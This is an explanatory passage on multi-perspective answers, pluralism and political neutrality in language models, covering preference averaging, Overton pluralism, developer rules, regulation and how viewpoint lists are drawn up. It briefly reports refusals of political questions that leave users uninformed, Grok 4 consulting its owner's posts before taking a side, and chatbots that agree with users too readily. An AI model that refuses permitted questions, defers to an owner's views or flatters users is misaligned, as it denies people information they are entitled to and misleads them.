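# Multi-Perspective Answers to Contested Questions in Language Models

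## What a multi-perspective answer is, and three meanings of pluralism

A multi-perspective answer is one response that sets out several competing viewpoints on a question. A viewpoint here is a position that an identifiable group of people holds, together with the reasons for it. Encyclopaedias and school textbooks have long treated contested questions this way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often do the same when people ask about abortion, gun control or immigration.

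One contested question is "Should our city adopt rent control?" Rent control is a legal limit on how much landlords may charge or how fast they may raise rents. People disagree partly about facts, such as whether a limit leads owners to build less. They also disagree about whether a current tenant's security matters more than an owner's freedom to set a price, which no study will settle. A model could recommend a policy, decline to answer, or explain what different people think and why. The city in this example is imaginary, as are the opinions and percentages given for it below.

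Researchers discuss the last kind of answer under the heading of pluralism. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguished three meanings of the word, and later surveys have kept their terms. They drew the distinction out of concern that the usual training methods fit a model to an average of human preferences, which can hide disagreement.

### How training can hide a disagreement

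Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this training pushes the model to give an answer to a question about as often as internet users write it. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses so that it behaves like an assistant.

Preference training comes next. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores responses, and then adjust the language model until it produces responses with high scores. This classic method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant without the separate reward model and another, Anthropic's Constitutional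 AI, in which a language model judges the responses against a written set of principles.

The averaging happens in the score. The standard method assumes that each response *a* has a single score *u(a)*, and that the chance of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

The same *u* applies to every rater, and the data do not include which rater made which choice. Suppose raters compare an answer in favour of rent control with an answer against it. If half of them firmly support rent control and half firmly oppose it, each answer wins half the time. The same happens if none of them cares and they each toss a coin. The two answers get equal scores in both cases, although only the first group disagrees about rent control.

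Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this pooling amounts to. They proved that, given unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, the fitted scores rank responses exactly as an old voting rule would, the Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \succ b),$$

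where *A* is the set of responses and a response counts as beating itself half the time. Now add a bland third answer on rent control, something about balancing everyone's interests. Let 45% of raters prefer the answer in favour, then the bland one, then the answer against. Another 45% have the reverse order, and the remaining 10% like the bland answer best and split evenly on the other two. The bland answer beats each rival 55% of the time and has a Borda count of about 0.53, while the other two have 0.48 each. Training therefore pushes the model towards an answer that nine raters in ten did not want most. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the same tendency in general terms: the Borda rule favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement.

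The arithmetic would be the same if the third answer laid out both cases in full, so preference training can also produce multi-perspective answers if enough raters rank them first or second. Whether enough raters do is an empirical question, and Sorensen and colleagues suspected that people's preference for assertive answers would make it less likely. Raters who prefer fuller answers may also be in the minority. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters want directness and 40% want nuanced caveats, so a model trained on the average will aim for directness.

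Losing a minority's preference can seriously harm that minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families, and their feedback favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. After training on this feedback, the chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who needed the grant may not learn that they could afford college.

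Some early evidence of the effect comes from real models, though they are old ones. Sorensen and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions, most of them from international opinion surveys, before and after the later stages of training, and compared the spread of the models' answers with the spread among people. In almost every case, the later stages moved the model further from the human answers. For one Google model, Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52, on a measure where 0 means identical. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more favourable account of open-ended questions. It finds that variety appears to fall largely because the later stages remove irrelevant or unhelpful content and produce longer responses, which combine what the model would previously have spread over several. The two findings are compatible, because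 an answer to a multiple-choice question can't contain more than one view.

### Correct answers, reasonable answers and the window

Sorensen and colleagues define *correct* and *reasonable* answers *y* to a query *x*. A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify or that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with. A reasonable answer is one that has "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" behind it or that "significant swaths of the population" would accept. Whoever applies the definition may add top-down restrictions, such as for safety.

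An answer is therefore reasonable if it has either evidence or popular support. A proposal about rents that hardly any resident has heard of qualifies if a few decent studies support it, and a proposal with thin evidence qualifies if a large part of the city wants it. The definition does not specify how large a "significant swath" has to be. What the city's current rent law permits is a different kind of question, since anyone can look up the answer. Presenting several "views" on it would be false balance, the error of treating a settled question as an open one.

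The Overton window of a query is the set of all its reasonable answers:

$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}.$$

A set of responses is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in the window. A single response can also be Overton-pluralistic if it brings all of those answers together. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its responses are, which the paper writes as *M(x) = W(x)*. The equality means that a model falls short if it leaves out a reasonable answer or includes an unreasonable one.

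The Overton window is named after Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. In the mid-1990s, according to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he was looking for a way to explain to potential donors how an organisation that neither fights elections nor votes on laws could still influence policy. As his colleague Lehman (2009) recalls, Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue along a vertical line from less free to more free, so that nobody would mistake it for the left-right spectrum. At any moment, a range of neighbouring policies on that line is politically acceptable, and a politician who backs something outside it risks losing office. The range can move, widen or shrink as society changes. Overton called it the window of political possibility. After he died in 2003,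 his colleagues renamed it the Overton window.

Sorensen and colleagues say in a footnote that they generalise the political term. Overton's window describes the policies, arranged along one line, that politicians can propose and still survive an election. Sorensen and colleagues use the term for the answers that a response ought to contain. These can be answers of any kind to any question, in no particular order and without a necessary middle. Evidence can qualify an answer for inclusion whether or not voters support it. For example, a city council candidate might lose an election by proposing a steep tax on land in place of rent control, but the tax could still be a reasonable answer to the question about rents.

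### One question, three kinds of pluralism

Suppose that the window for the rent control question holds four viewpoints. An Overton-pluralistic model would give something like this answer every time:

> Many tenants and tenants' groups want rent control because a sudden increase can force a family out of the area where the parents work and the children go to school. Opponents say that a limit makes it less worthwhile to build or repair rental housing, so people looking for a flat later will find fewer. Some residents would limit yearly increases only in older buildings, to protect tenants without discouraging construction. Others would leave rents alone and help poorer households pay them, so that the cost falls on taxpayers instead of landlords.

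The definition allows the model to give its own opinion. The answer would still cover the window if it ended by calling one of the four cases the strongest.

A multi-perspective answer need not be this complete. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a large experiment on American political issues, tested a "balanced" response with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. On rent control, such a response would cover two of the four viewpoints above. Windows with more than two viewpoints are not unusual. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to choose between stricter gun control and broad gun rights, and found six distinct viewpoints in the replies.

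*Steerable pluralism* is about following an instruction. The user or developer names an attribute *a*, which can be a value, a school of thought or a group of people, and the model's response *M(x, a)* has to reflect it faithfully. A response does so when it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. Told to answer as a tenants' union would, a model might write:

> Yes. A tenant who gets notice of a 30% rent increase has a few weeks to find the money or leave. A legal limit ends that threat, and the city should apply it to new buildings too.

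Told to answer from a belief in strong property rights, the same model might write:

> No. The owner paid for the building and carries the risk of empty flats and broken boilers. The owner and tenant should agree on the rent between themselves, and the city should stay out of it.

Each answer is one-sided, and each is correct by this standard. The attribute does not always determine a single answer. If the instruction is to answer as "renters in this city", the renters may disagree, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the steered response may then need to include a window of answers.

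*Distributional pluralism* concerns many responses taken together. A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a population *G* if it is as likely to give any answer *y* as the people in *G* are. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, if 70% of a population holds an opinion, the model produces that opinion 70% of the time. For the imaginary city, with each run in a separate conversation, the responses would look like this:

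| The whole answer in one run | Residents with this view | Expected runs out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, people need protection from sudden increases." | 40% | 4 |
| "No, we would end up with fewer flats to rent." | 30% | 3 |
| "Only for older buildings, and only on yearly increases." | 20% | 2 |
| "No, help poorer tenants with the rent instead." | 10% | 1 |

Somebody who asks once gets one row of the table and no hint that the others exist, so the property is a poor fit for a resident who wants to think the matter through. It suits a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying real respondents, one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. They accept that the two aims can conflict. Few people answer a pollster's question about rent control with an even-handed review of four positions, so a model that imitated the population would seldom write one either.

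The multi-perspective answer is closest to Overton pluralism, the least studied of the three aims. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) looked for studies that tie one of these aims to evidence from an actual group of people. They found 29 papers and counted several more than once because those papers pursued more than one aim or compared more than one kind of group. Of the 38 resulting entries, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and 4 Overton pluralism.

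### Responses that resemble a multi-perspective answer

Several other responses also avoid taking an obvious side and are easily lumped together as "neutral". The simplest is a refusal, such as "I can't help with political questions", which leaves the resident who asked about rent control no better informed. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, grant that a refusal is safe, easy to understand, and treats all viewpoints alike. But it also frustrates people and can keep useful information from them, for example from members of a minority who want to know their rights. Stray and colleagues add that a response with no political slant can still win less approval than another response would, and they give refusal as their example.

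A vague centrist answer is harder to spot. An example is "Rent control has benefits and drawbacks, and a moderate approach that balances the interests of tenants and landlords is probably best." This sounds like a survey of opinion, but it gives no one's reasons and recommends a moderate approach. Fisher and colleagues observe that moderate views are a political position like any other. In the imaginary city, the answer is close to the view of the 20% who want a limited law, and it leaves out the arguments of the other 80%. Poole-Dayan and colleagues make the same point about measurement, noting that a model can seem neutral because it gives one centrist or generic answer that leaves out minority viewpoints.

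The model may also withhold its opinion and stop there: "I don't take sides on housing policy. Rent control is a legal limit on rents, and it is up to residents and their representatives to decide whether to adopt it." This reply may be accurate, but it resembles what Fisher and colleagues call avoidance, a response that is related to the question but does not address it. In their example, someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools, and the model replies with the age range of the pupils. Withholding an opinion is separate from reporting other people's views, and a model can do either without the other.

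Fisher and colleagues also sorted the responses of several models into such categories. On political opinion questions, they labelled 99.3% of the responses from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, as "reasonable pluralism", their term for presenting all reasonable viewpoints. The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that free societies will always contain conflicting but reasonable views of life. The 99.3% figure calls for some caution because GPT-4o did the labelling itself, and when two people checked a sample of the labels, the rate of agreement was 75%. The label also records only the form of a response. To find out whether a response covers all the viewpoints people hold, one has to compare it with a list of them.

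### Why want pluralism, and what its proponents concede

Sorensen and colleagues give several reasons for wanting pluralism, and different reasons support different kinds. Users with different values will want to adapt a model to their needs, within whatever limits its developer sets, which supports steerable pluralism. Methods that fit the average discard differences between people as noise, but those differences are information, so there is reason to model the whole spread of opinion. General-purpose models serve so many people and tasks that testing them against one averaged standard reveals little about how well they work for any one person or task, which is a reason to measure every kind of pluralism.

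The main arguments for answers that lay out several viewpoints are two others. The first is that when many answers are reasonable, a model that gives only one may have arrived at it by accident or through a bias. Sorensen and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots' confident but inconsistent or opinionated advice affected users' later judgments. If a model tells a council member to vote for rent control and the next day tells a colleague to vote against it, neither has learned much about the policy. The second argument is that people deliberate better when they encounter diverse ideas. Sorensen and colleagues also appeal to political thinkers, including Alexis de Tocqueville and Isaiah Berlin, who held that living with competing values is good in itself. The argument about arbitrary answers is stronger because readers can accept it without sharing that ideal.

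In the same paper, Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the Overton window is hard to define and apply. Expert panels could judge which answers are reasonable, but not for millions of questions. Researchers could instead survey a population, group similar replies, and then poll people on which groups are reasonable, requiring some minimum level of support. If the window is badly drawn, models may add to false balance. One remedy would be for models to state how much support or certainty each answer has, which they did poorly in 2024. Overton pluralism also needs room for a long response, so it doesn't work where the answer must be a single word or number. Sorensen and colleagues call it a fairer way to respond, but accept that it may never be completely neutral.

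The other two kinds also have problems. With steerable pluralism, someone must decide which attributes are off limits, and a broad label such as "tenants" can encourage stereotyped answers. A distributionally pluralistic model repeats common opinions more often, even when they are harmful. It also needs a target population, and the right one is unclear for a chatbot with users all over the world. For many open-ended questions, nobody has measured how common each answer is. Some kinds of pluralism are also unwanted in certain settings. For example, a company that runs a customer service line does not want answers that vary in proportion to public opinion.

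Sorensen and colleagues say explicitly that they did not try to settle to whom, or to what, developers should align a model. Their definitions call for including every reasonable answer on rent control, but do not specify whom a developer should ask which answers are reasonable.

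## Who decides which viewpoints are included

The list of main views that a model presents on a question such as rent control may come from a company's rules, a government's contract terms, a set of training examples, the model's own recall, a poll, or the person asking. A working chatbot combines several of these sources. For example, a company's rule may require balance, while the people who label its training data decide what counts as balanced and the model supplies the views.

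### Developers' written rules

The companies behind the main chatbots publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in February 2025 and described the approach as "defaulting to objectivity while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the spec's rules. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the model should not steer users by stressing some perspectives and omitting others. Asked about climate policy, for instance, it should give both the economic and the environmental arguments.

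OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 and kept this default. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) says the request has to be explicit. The model should not give a left-wing answer because it guesses that a user would like one.

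Under the Spec, OpenAI sets the rules, app developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. The February 2025 version made objectivity a "user-level" rule, which users can explicitly override, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A user can therefore ask for the case against rent control and get only that.

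An app developer can narrow the list of viewpoints before any resident sees it. Suppose a landlords' association builds a housing adviser on an OpenAI model. The association may give the adviser a special role, but according to Maginative it may not present the adviser as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to keep developers' instructions private by default, but not to apply them quietly in a way that would mislead the user. It made an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential by the developer. Under that exception, a resident might never learn that the association had shortened the list.

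Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis", according to *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* (Roytburg, 2025). In its standing instructions, the company tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms, and be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means explaining an opposing view so well that people who hold it believe the speaker does too. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions.

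When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it set the narrower goal that they "understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue", though many issues have more than two sides. In its published instructions for the chatbot Grok, Elon Musk's company xAI has told it to look for sources that represent all parties to a controversy. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it search for Musk's posts on the subject. xAI then added an instruction for Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

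A company's rules therefore state what it considers a fair answer, and its staff can train and test models against them. The rules are public, so outsiders can criticise them. But they describe how to treat views without specifying which views to include. Someone must decide whether rent control has two sides or four before a model can give each side "equal depth". Models also don't always follow the rules. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

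### Governments as buyers and regulators

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted by Roytburg. It doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

The order sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can meet this visibility requirement by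 disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, specification or test results.

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending, issued the procurement guidance in December 2025 as memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must write the two principles into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. They must also obtain basic documents from the vendor, including its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor that doesn't correct a noncompliant model can lose the contract and be charged for removing the system.

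Neither document lists the legitimate views on any question, so an agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about housing policy would still depend on the vendor to choose which views on rent control to include. The two documents instead create records and a financial reason to avoid complaints of bias. A government is also a party to many of the disputes on which it would like a neutral answer. The order, for example, describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology, and names ideas such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as part of it. A response that explains what supporters and opponents of DEI programmes believe favours neither side, so it would seem to comply. But a vendor that fears losing a contract has a reason to cover the named ideas less fully.

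China regulates content directly. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to undermine state power. Those rules leave little room for an answer to include the view that the Communist Party should not govern alone, however many people hold it.

### Dataset builders and annotators

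A model learns a rule about balance largely from the people who write its sample answers and compare its responses. When these workers settle on the categories for sorting opinions, they are choosing which of a society's opinions count as legitimate, though they seldom think of it that way. If annotators can label a comment on rent control only "for", "against" or "neutral", they will probably put a resident who wants limits in older buildings under "neutral", together with residents who have no opinion.

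In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) traces this kind of narrowing through a project that trained an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Thirty community organisations took part over two years. Participants proposed 634 concepts for judging a public space, and workshops narrowed these to six criteria, such as safety, comfort and accessibility. The dataset contained 37,710 pairwise comparisons of 13,462 images. To train the model, the project reduced these comparisons by majority vote to pairs of a better and a worse image.

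Evaluators favoured the trained model more often than the original. But they also often gave neutral verdicts, which Mushkani points out can mean that the image is ambiguous, that its good and bad points balance out, or that people disagree. A training pair with a winner and a loser can't record any of this. The project involved images, but builders of text datasets follow the same steps when they merge similar opinions and take a majority label.

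The choice of workers also matters. Fisher and colleagues note that the people who supply training data or feedback can introduce bias, often unintentionally and sometimes on purpose. Users have almost no way to spot this because companies usually keep their annotation guidelines and the makeup of their workforce private, even though their written rules are public.

### The model's own list

The easiest way to gather viewpoints is to ask the model. According to *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026), developers commonly prompt a model for several perspectives, filter its outputs for safety and acceptability, or train it further on a curated set of positions. Prompting needs only a question, which matters because no survey organisation could poll people on everything users ask.

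The viewpoints in a model's answer come from what it has learned about who believes what. People who write a lot online are likely to influence this more than people who don't, and later training changes the selection again. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a diverse response may still include viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't support. A model asked for five views on rent control will usually give five, whether residents hold three or eight.

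The list can also change for reasons unrelated to the question. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Models also generate text partly at random. Even a model that is neutral on average could therefore give a biased answer, as Fisher and colleagues observe, and most users see only one answer.

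A model's list of viewpoints can still be a good first draft, especially on a question that nobody has polled. But someone has to compare the list with what people think, because asking the model whether anything is missing may not help if a view never appeared in its training data.

### Polling the public, and where to draw the line

A survey brings in those people directly. In the simplest version, researchers group the replies and keep the views with enough support. For a population *P* and a threshold *t*, the window is

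$$W_t(P) = \{\,v : s_P(v) \ge t\,\},$$

where *s_P(v)* is the share of the population that holds view *v*. Everything then depends on the population and the threshold.

In an invented example, a country where voting is voluntary asks its citizens whether it should become compulsory, and their replies fall into five groups. The table gives the results for this country, for a second invented country that already fines people for not voting, and for the two combined, assuming equal populations.

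| View | First country | Second country | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep voting voluntary, since a right includes the freedom not to use it | 48% | 22% | 35% |
| Fine people who don't vote, so that politicians can't ignore them | 27% | 55% | 41% |
| Make voting easier instead, with a public holiday and more polling stations | 14% | 4% | 9% |
| Require people to turn up, but add "none of these" to the ballot | 7% | 16% | 11.5% |
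| Choose the parliament by lot, like a jury | 4% | 3% | 3.5% |

In the first country, a 10% threshold keeps three views (voluntary voting, fines and easier voting) and leaves out the views of 11% of citizens. A 5% threshold also keeps the "none of these" ballot and leaves out the views of 4%. Choosing the parliament by lot falls below both thresholds. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable view requires either popular support or some evidence, so choosing by lot could still count as reasonable if there were some evidence for it.

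In the second country, both thresholds keep the same three views (fines, voluntary voting and the "none of these" ballot) and exclude easier voting. If a developer pools the two countries and applies the 10% threshold, the same three remain. A citizen of the first country would then read about an idea that 7% of fellow citizens support but not about one that 14% support. Global chatbots face this problem all the time, and there is little research to guide their developers. Wu and Bodhwani searched for work available up to mid-October 2026 and found only a few eligible studies of Overton pluralism, all of which treated a population as a whole rather than comparing countries or subgroups.

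Even inside one country, an average can hide a group. Wu and Bodhwani write the overall share of an answer as a weighted sum over separate groups, which for a view *v* is

$$s_P(v) = \sum_g w_g\, s_g(v),$$

where *w_g* is group *g*'s part of the population and *s_g(v)* is the view's support within it. The 4% who would choose a parliament by lot might be scattered evenly. They might also amount to 40% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population. A national threshold treats the two cases alike, though in the second case the answer would leave out one of that group's main opinions.

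Sample size also affects which views are included. With 1,000 respondents, a view with 7% true support will usually measure between about 5.4% and 8.6%, above the 5% threshold. With 200 respondents, the range is about 3.5% to 10.5%, so the view could miss the 5% threshold or even pass the 10% one by chance. How researchers group replies can matter just as much. If they split support for easier voting into 8% for a holiday and 6% for more polling stations, neither view passes the 10% threshold. If they merge easier voting with voluntary voting, the combined view has 62% support, but the answer may leave out the proposal to make voting easier.

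### Choosing a small set in proportion

A threshold doesn't account for how much room an answer has. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's judgements into one decision, offers methods that start from a fixed number of places. Participants mark the candidate statements they approve of, and the task is to choose *k* statements that represent the participants fairly.

Picking the most approved statements can fill an answer with repetitions of one viewpoint. Suppose the candidates in the first country include three wordings of the case for voluntary voting, and the same 48% of citizens approve all three. An answer with room for three statements would include only that case. A simple proportional method avoids this by choosing the most approved statement, setting aside everyone who approves it, and repeating the process with those who remain. If each citizen approves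 only statements of their own view, the first round selects voluntary voting and sets aside 48 of every 100 citizens. Fines win the second round with 27 of the remaining 52, and easier voting wins the third with 14 of the remaining 25.

This method meets a standard called justified representation, which Aziz, Brill and colleagues introduced for committee elections. With *n* participants and *k* places, if at least *n/k* people all approve the same statement, at least one of them must approve a statement in the final set. An answer with ten places therefore guarantees this only to groups of 10% or more, and the 7% who want a "none of these" ballot would need fifteen places for the same guarantee. Limiting the number of places thus works much like setting a minimum group size, even when nobody has chosen one. A smaller group's view can still be included without the guarantee, as easier voting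 was here.

These methods need candidate statements. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) proposes using a language model to draft them from what participants wrote in their own words and to predict which participants would approve each one. People no longer have to read hundreds of candidates, but the fairness of the result depends partly on how well the model predicts the approval of people whose views may be unusual.

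### Asking the public to write the rules

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a broader consultation in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI*, by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, describes how they invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on an online platform, which also sorted them into groups with similar opinions. The researchers kept statements with broad support across the groups, turned them into a set of principles, and trained a model on them.

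One of those principles called for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation". The participants had thus endorsed multi-perspective answers, but they had not said which sides a situation has. The selection method also favoured agreement, so it left out statements that split the opinion groups, such as whether a model should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. Favouring agreement is sensible for a rulebook, which has to tell the model to do one thing, but it would be the wrong method for a list of viewpoints, which needs the statements that divide people.

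OpenAI also ran pilot studies for the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company said that early findings had led to some changes but that the studies were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet". In both cases the company decided what to do with the results. Mushkani distinguishes processes that give advice from processes whose outcome binds the organisation that runs them. An advisory process can improve a list of views, but the company remains free to ignore it.

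### The reader

Finally, the person who asked can decide, by requesting a particular view, asking for more views, or saying which ones to drop. Ghosh and colleagues propose supporting this with a "multi-persona" interface, which would present several characters at once, each with a different outlook or area of expertise. The reader could view them side by side, or show and hide them with a control. They hope that comparing the answers will make readers think harder than a single polished reply would, but their paper is a literature review, and they call for experiments to test this.

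Letting readers choose the viewpoints respects their freedom and means that no single list has to suit everyone. But someone still has to decide which views to offer. A resident who has never heard of rent subsidies is unlikely to ask for the case in favour of them, and the same underlying model will typically generate what all the characters say. Readers may also choose badly by their own standards. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted and preferred chatbots that agreed with them too readily. If readers can hide the views they dislike, many may end up with a chatbot that repeats their own.

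Readers are therefore better suited to adjusting a list of viewpoints than to compiling one. If the model presents a full set of views by default and lets readers narrow it, the resident at least has a chance to learn about the subsidies.

### Is any of these choices neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible even in theory. They say the ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks highly. Staying silent isn't neutral either, because inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Nor could anyone confirm neutrality, whether it depends on consequences, which are uncertain, or on intentions, which outsiders can't fully know.

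*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on inconsistent ideals in AI, notes that the political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and held that no one could achieve all three at once. An institution has neutral aims if it doesn't set out to promote one way of life. It has neutral effects only if no way of life gains or loses followers because of it, which Rawls thought impossible. A chatbot may include the case for choosing a parliament by lot for the sake of fairness, but doing so will also introduce many people to the idea.

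Fisher and colleagues add to these reasons the technical ones already mentioned, biased data and randomness in each response. They also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. Neutrality protects people's freedom to make up their own minds and reflects how hard it is to know which view is best. But some people want a model that states an opinion, companies have a right to free speech, and treating both sides equally may require including weaker information when one side's sources are less reliable.

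The paper's conclusion is practical, as the second half of its title, *But Here Is How to Approximate It*, shows. It borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", then describes eight ways to approximate it and rates each for usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness between viewpoints, and the user's control over what information to see.

| Technique | What it involves | Qualities it lacks, in their rating |
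|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Saying something related instead | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labelling a slanted response as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | Responding alike whoever is asking | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Giving users a system that shares their leaning | Safety, fairness |
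| System transparency | Disclosing the leaning of a whole system | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Having many systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

No technique has all five qualities. The multi-perspective answer, called reasonable pluralism, does well on fairness and user control. It does less well on clarity because a long response can overload the reader, and on safety partly because it may make a poorly supported view look respectable. Fisher and colleagues add that defining a "reasonable" viewpoint is contentious, and that Rawls deliberately left the word vague.

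The theoretical argument is convincing against claims of perfect neutrality, but it doesn't rule out degrees of neutrality. A list that omits the view of 48% of citizens is less neutral than one that omits the view of 4%, and people can recognize this without being perfectly neutral themselves. It is harder to compare two lists that each leave out something different. Knowing that neutrality is a matter of degree doesn't settle which list is more neutral, so a developer has to decide which omission matters more and should be prepared to give a reason.

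### Objections to the window as a list

Several papers from 2026 go further and question whether models should aim for a list of views at all. Ratto and colleagues complain that Overton pluralism reduces disagreement to listing views. Their most basic objection is that nobody has said what counts as "reasonable", or for whom. Mushkani makes the point in terms of power, distinguishing systems that produce diverse outputs from systems that let the people affected contest the categories behind those outputs. Tenants, for example, might find their opinion on the list but still object that the question treats housing only as a market, and they have limited say unless they can get the question changed.

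A developer can answer much of this question by naming an owner for the list of viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani hold that anyone who claims pluralism should state whose preferences define success. People can check and dispute the claim "These are the views that at least 5% of adults in this country hold, according to a survey in March", but not "these are the reasonable views". Mushkani accepts that systems must simplify, and considers this acceptable when the scope is limited, the builders document their reasons and keep a record of alternatives and dissent, and the people affected can demand a revision or appeal. These conditions would make the list's owner accountable. They don't settle the political question of whether a company, a parliament or a citizens' panel should own the list, and better survey methods can't settle it either.

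The next objection is that the range of viewpoints that qualify for inclusion changes over time. Ratto and colleagues call lists inherently unstable, since new viewpoints emerge and others recede as circumstances change. In the invented country, a scandal over low turnout might raise support for the "none of these" ballot from 7% to 12% within months. A model trained on the earlier survey would still leave it out, even though its support now exceeds the 10% threshold.

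This is a reason to maintain the list rather than abandon it. Joseph Overton expected his window to shift, and opinion polls are useful although they go out of date. Ratto and colleagues themselves favour representations that developers update through feedback and outside data. It would help if each list carried a date and its owner said in advance what would trigger a review, such as an election or a new law. Regular surveys cost money, so in practice a developer could afford them for only a few dozen prominent disputes. For everything else, the developer would have to rely on the model's own list, whose date is less certain.

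Ratto and colleagues also object that a list cuts views off from the communities that hold them. They draw on the sociologist George Herbert Mead, who thought that people act on an understanding of what others expect of them in their various roles. A clinician, a hospital administrator and a patients' advocate may disagree about a treatment, each with different duties and a different idea of good evidence. A line such as "some people worry about the cost" omits this context, so the reader can't tell whether the worry comes from a patient facing the bill or an official with a budget to balance.

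One proposed remedy is to attach each view to a role. A developer would record what position the role represents, where it is relevant, its obligations, what evidence it may use, how it relates to other roles, and when it should give way or refer a matter to someone else. Roles are meant to differ from demographic profiles, so "tenants' union representative" would qualify but "woman aged 30 to 45" would not. The system should also log why it chose a role and whether anyone objected.

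A defender of lists can accept most of this argument. A viewpoint, as defined earlier, already includes its reasons and an identifiable group that holds it, so a good answer about rent control would say that tenants' groups fear sudden rent increases and explain why. But a sentence or two can't convey how the groups depend on one another, for example that a landlord with one flat may side with tenants against a large property company. Roles could show this, but they would make the answer longer and risk stereotyping people, since many tenants oppose rent control and many owners support it. Ratto and colleagues have not yet built or tested their system, so it is unclear whether readers would understand a dispute better from roles than from a well-attributed list.

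## Settled facts, fringe views and false balance

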